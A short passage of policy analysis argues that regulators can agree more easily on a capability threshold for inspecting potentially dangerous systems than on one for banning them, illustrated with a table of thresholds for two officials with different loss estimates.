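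The decision rule supports a lower line for inspection because a mistaken inspection costs much less than a mistaken ban. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $400 million in delay, a fiftieth of the $20 billion that a ban would forgo, and would reliably catch a dangerous system. With the same twofold measurement error, the two officials would draw these lines:

| | Inspect above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
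| Official who expects a $100 billion loss | 16% of the danger level | 56% |
| Official who expects a $1 trillion loss | 10% | 24% |

Both thresholds would have to be set even lower to allow for delay and sudden jumps. But the officials disagree much less about when to inspect than about when to ban, so a legislature that cannot agree on the size of the catastrophe might still agree on where testing should begin.
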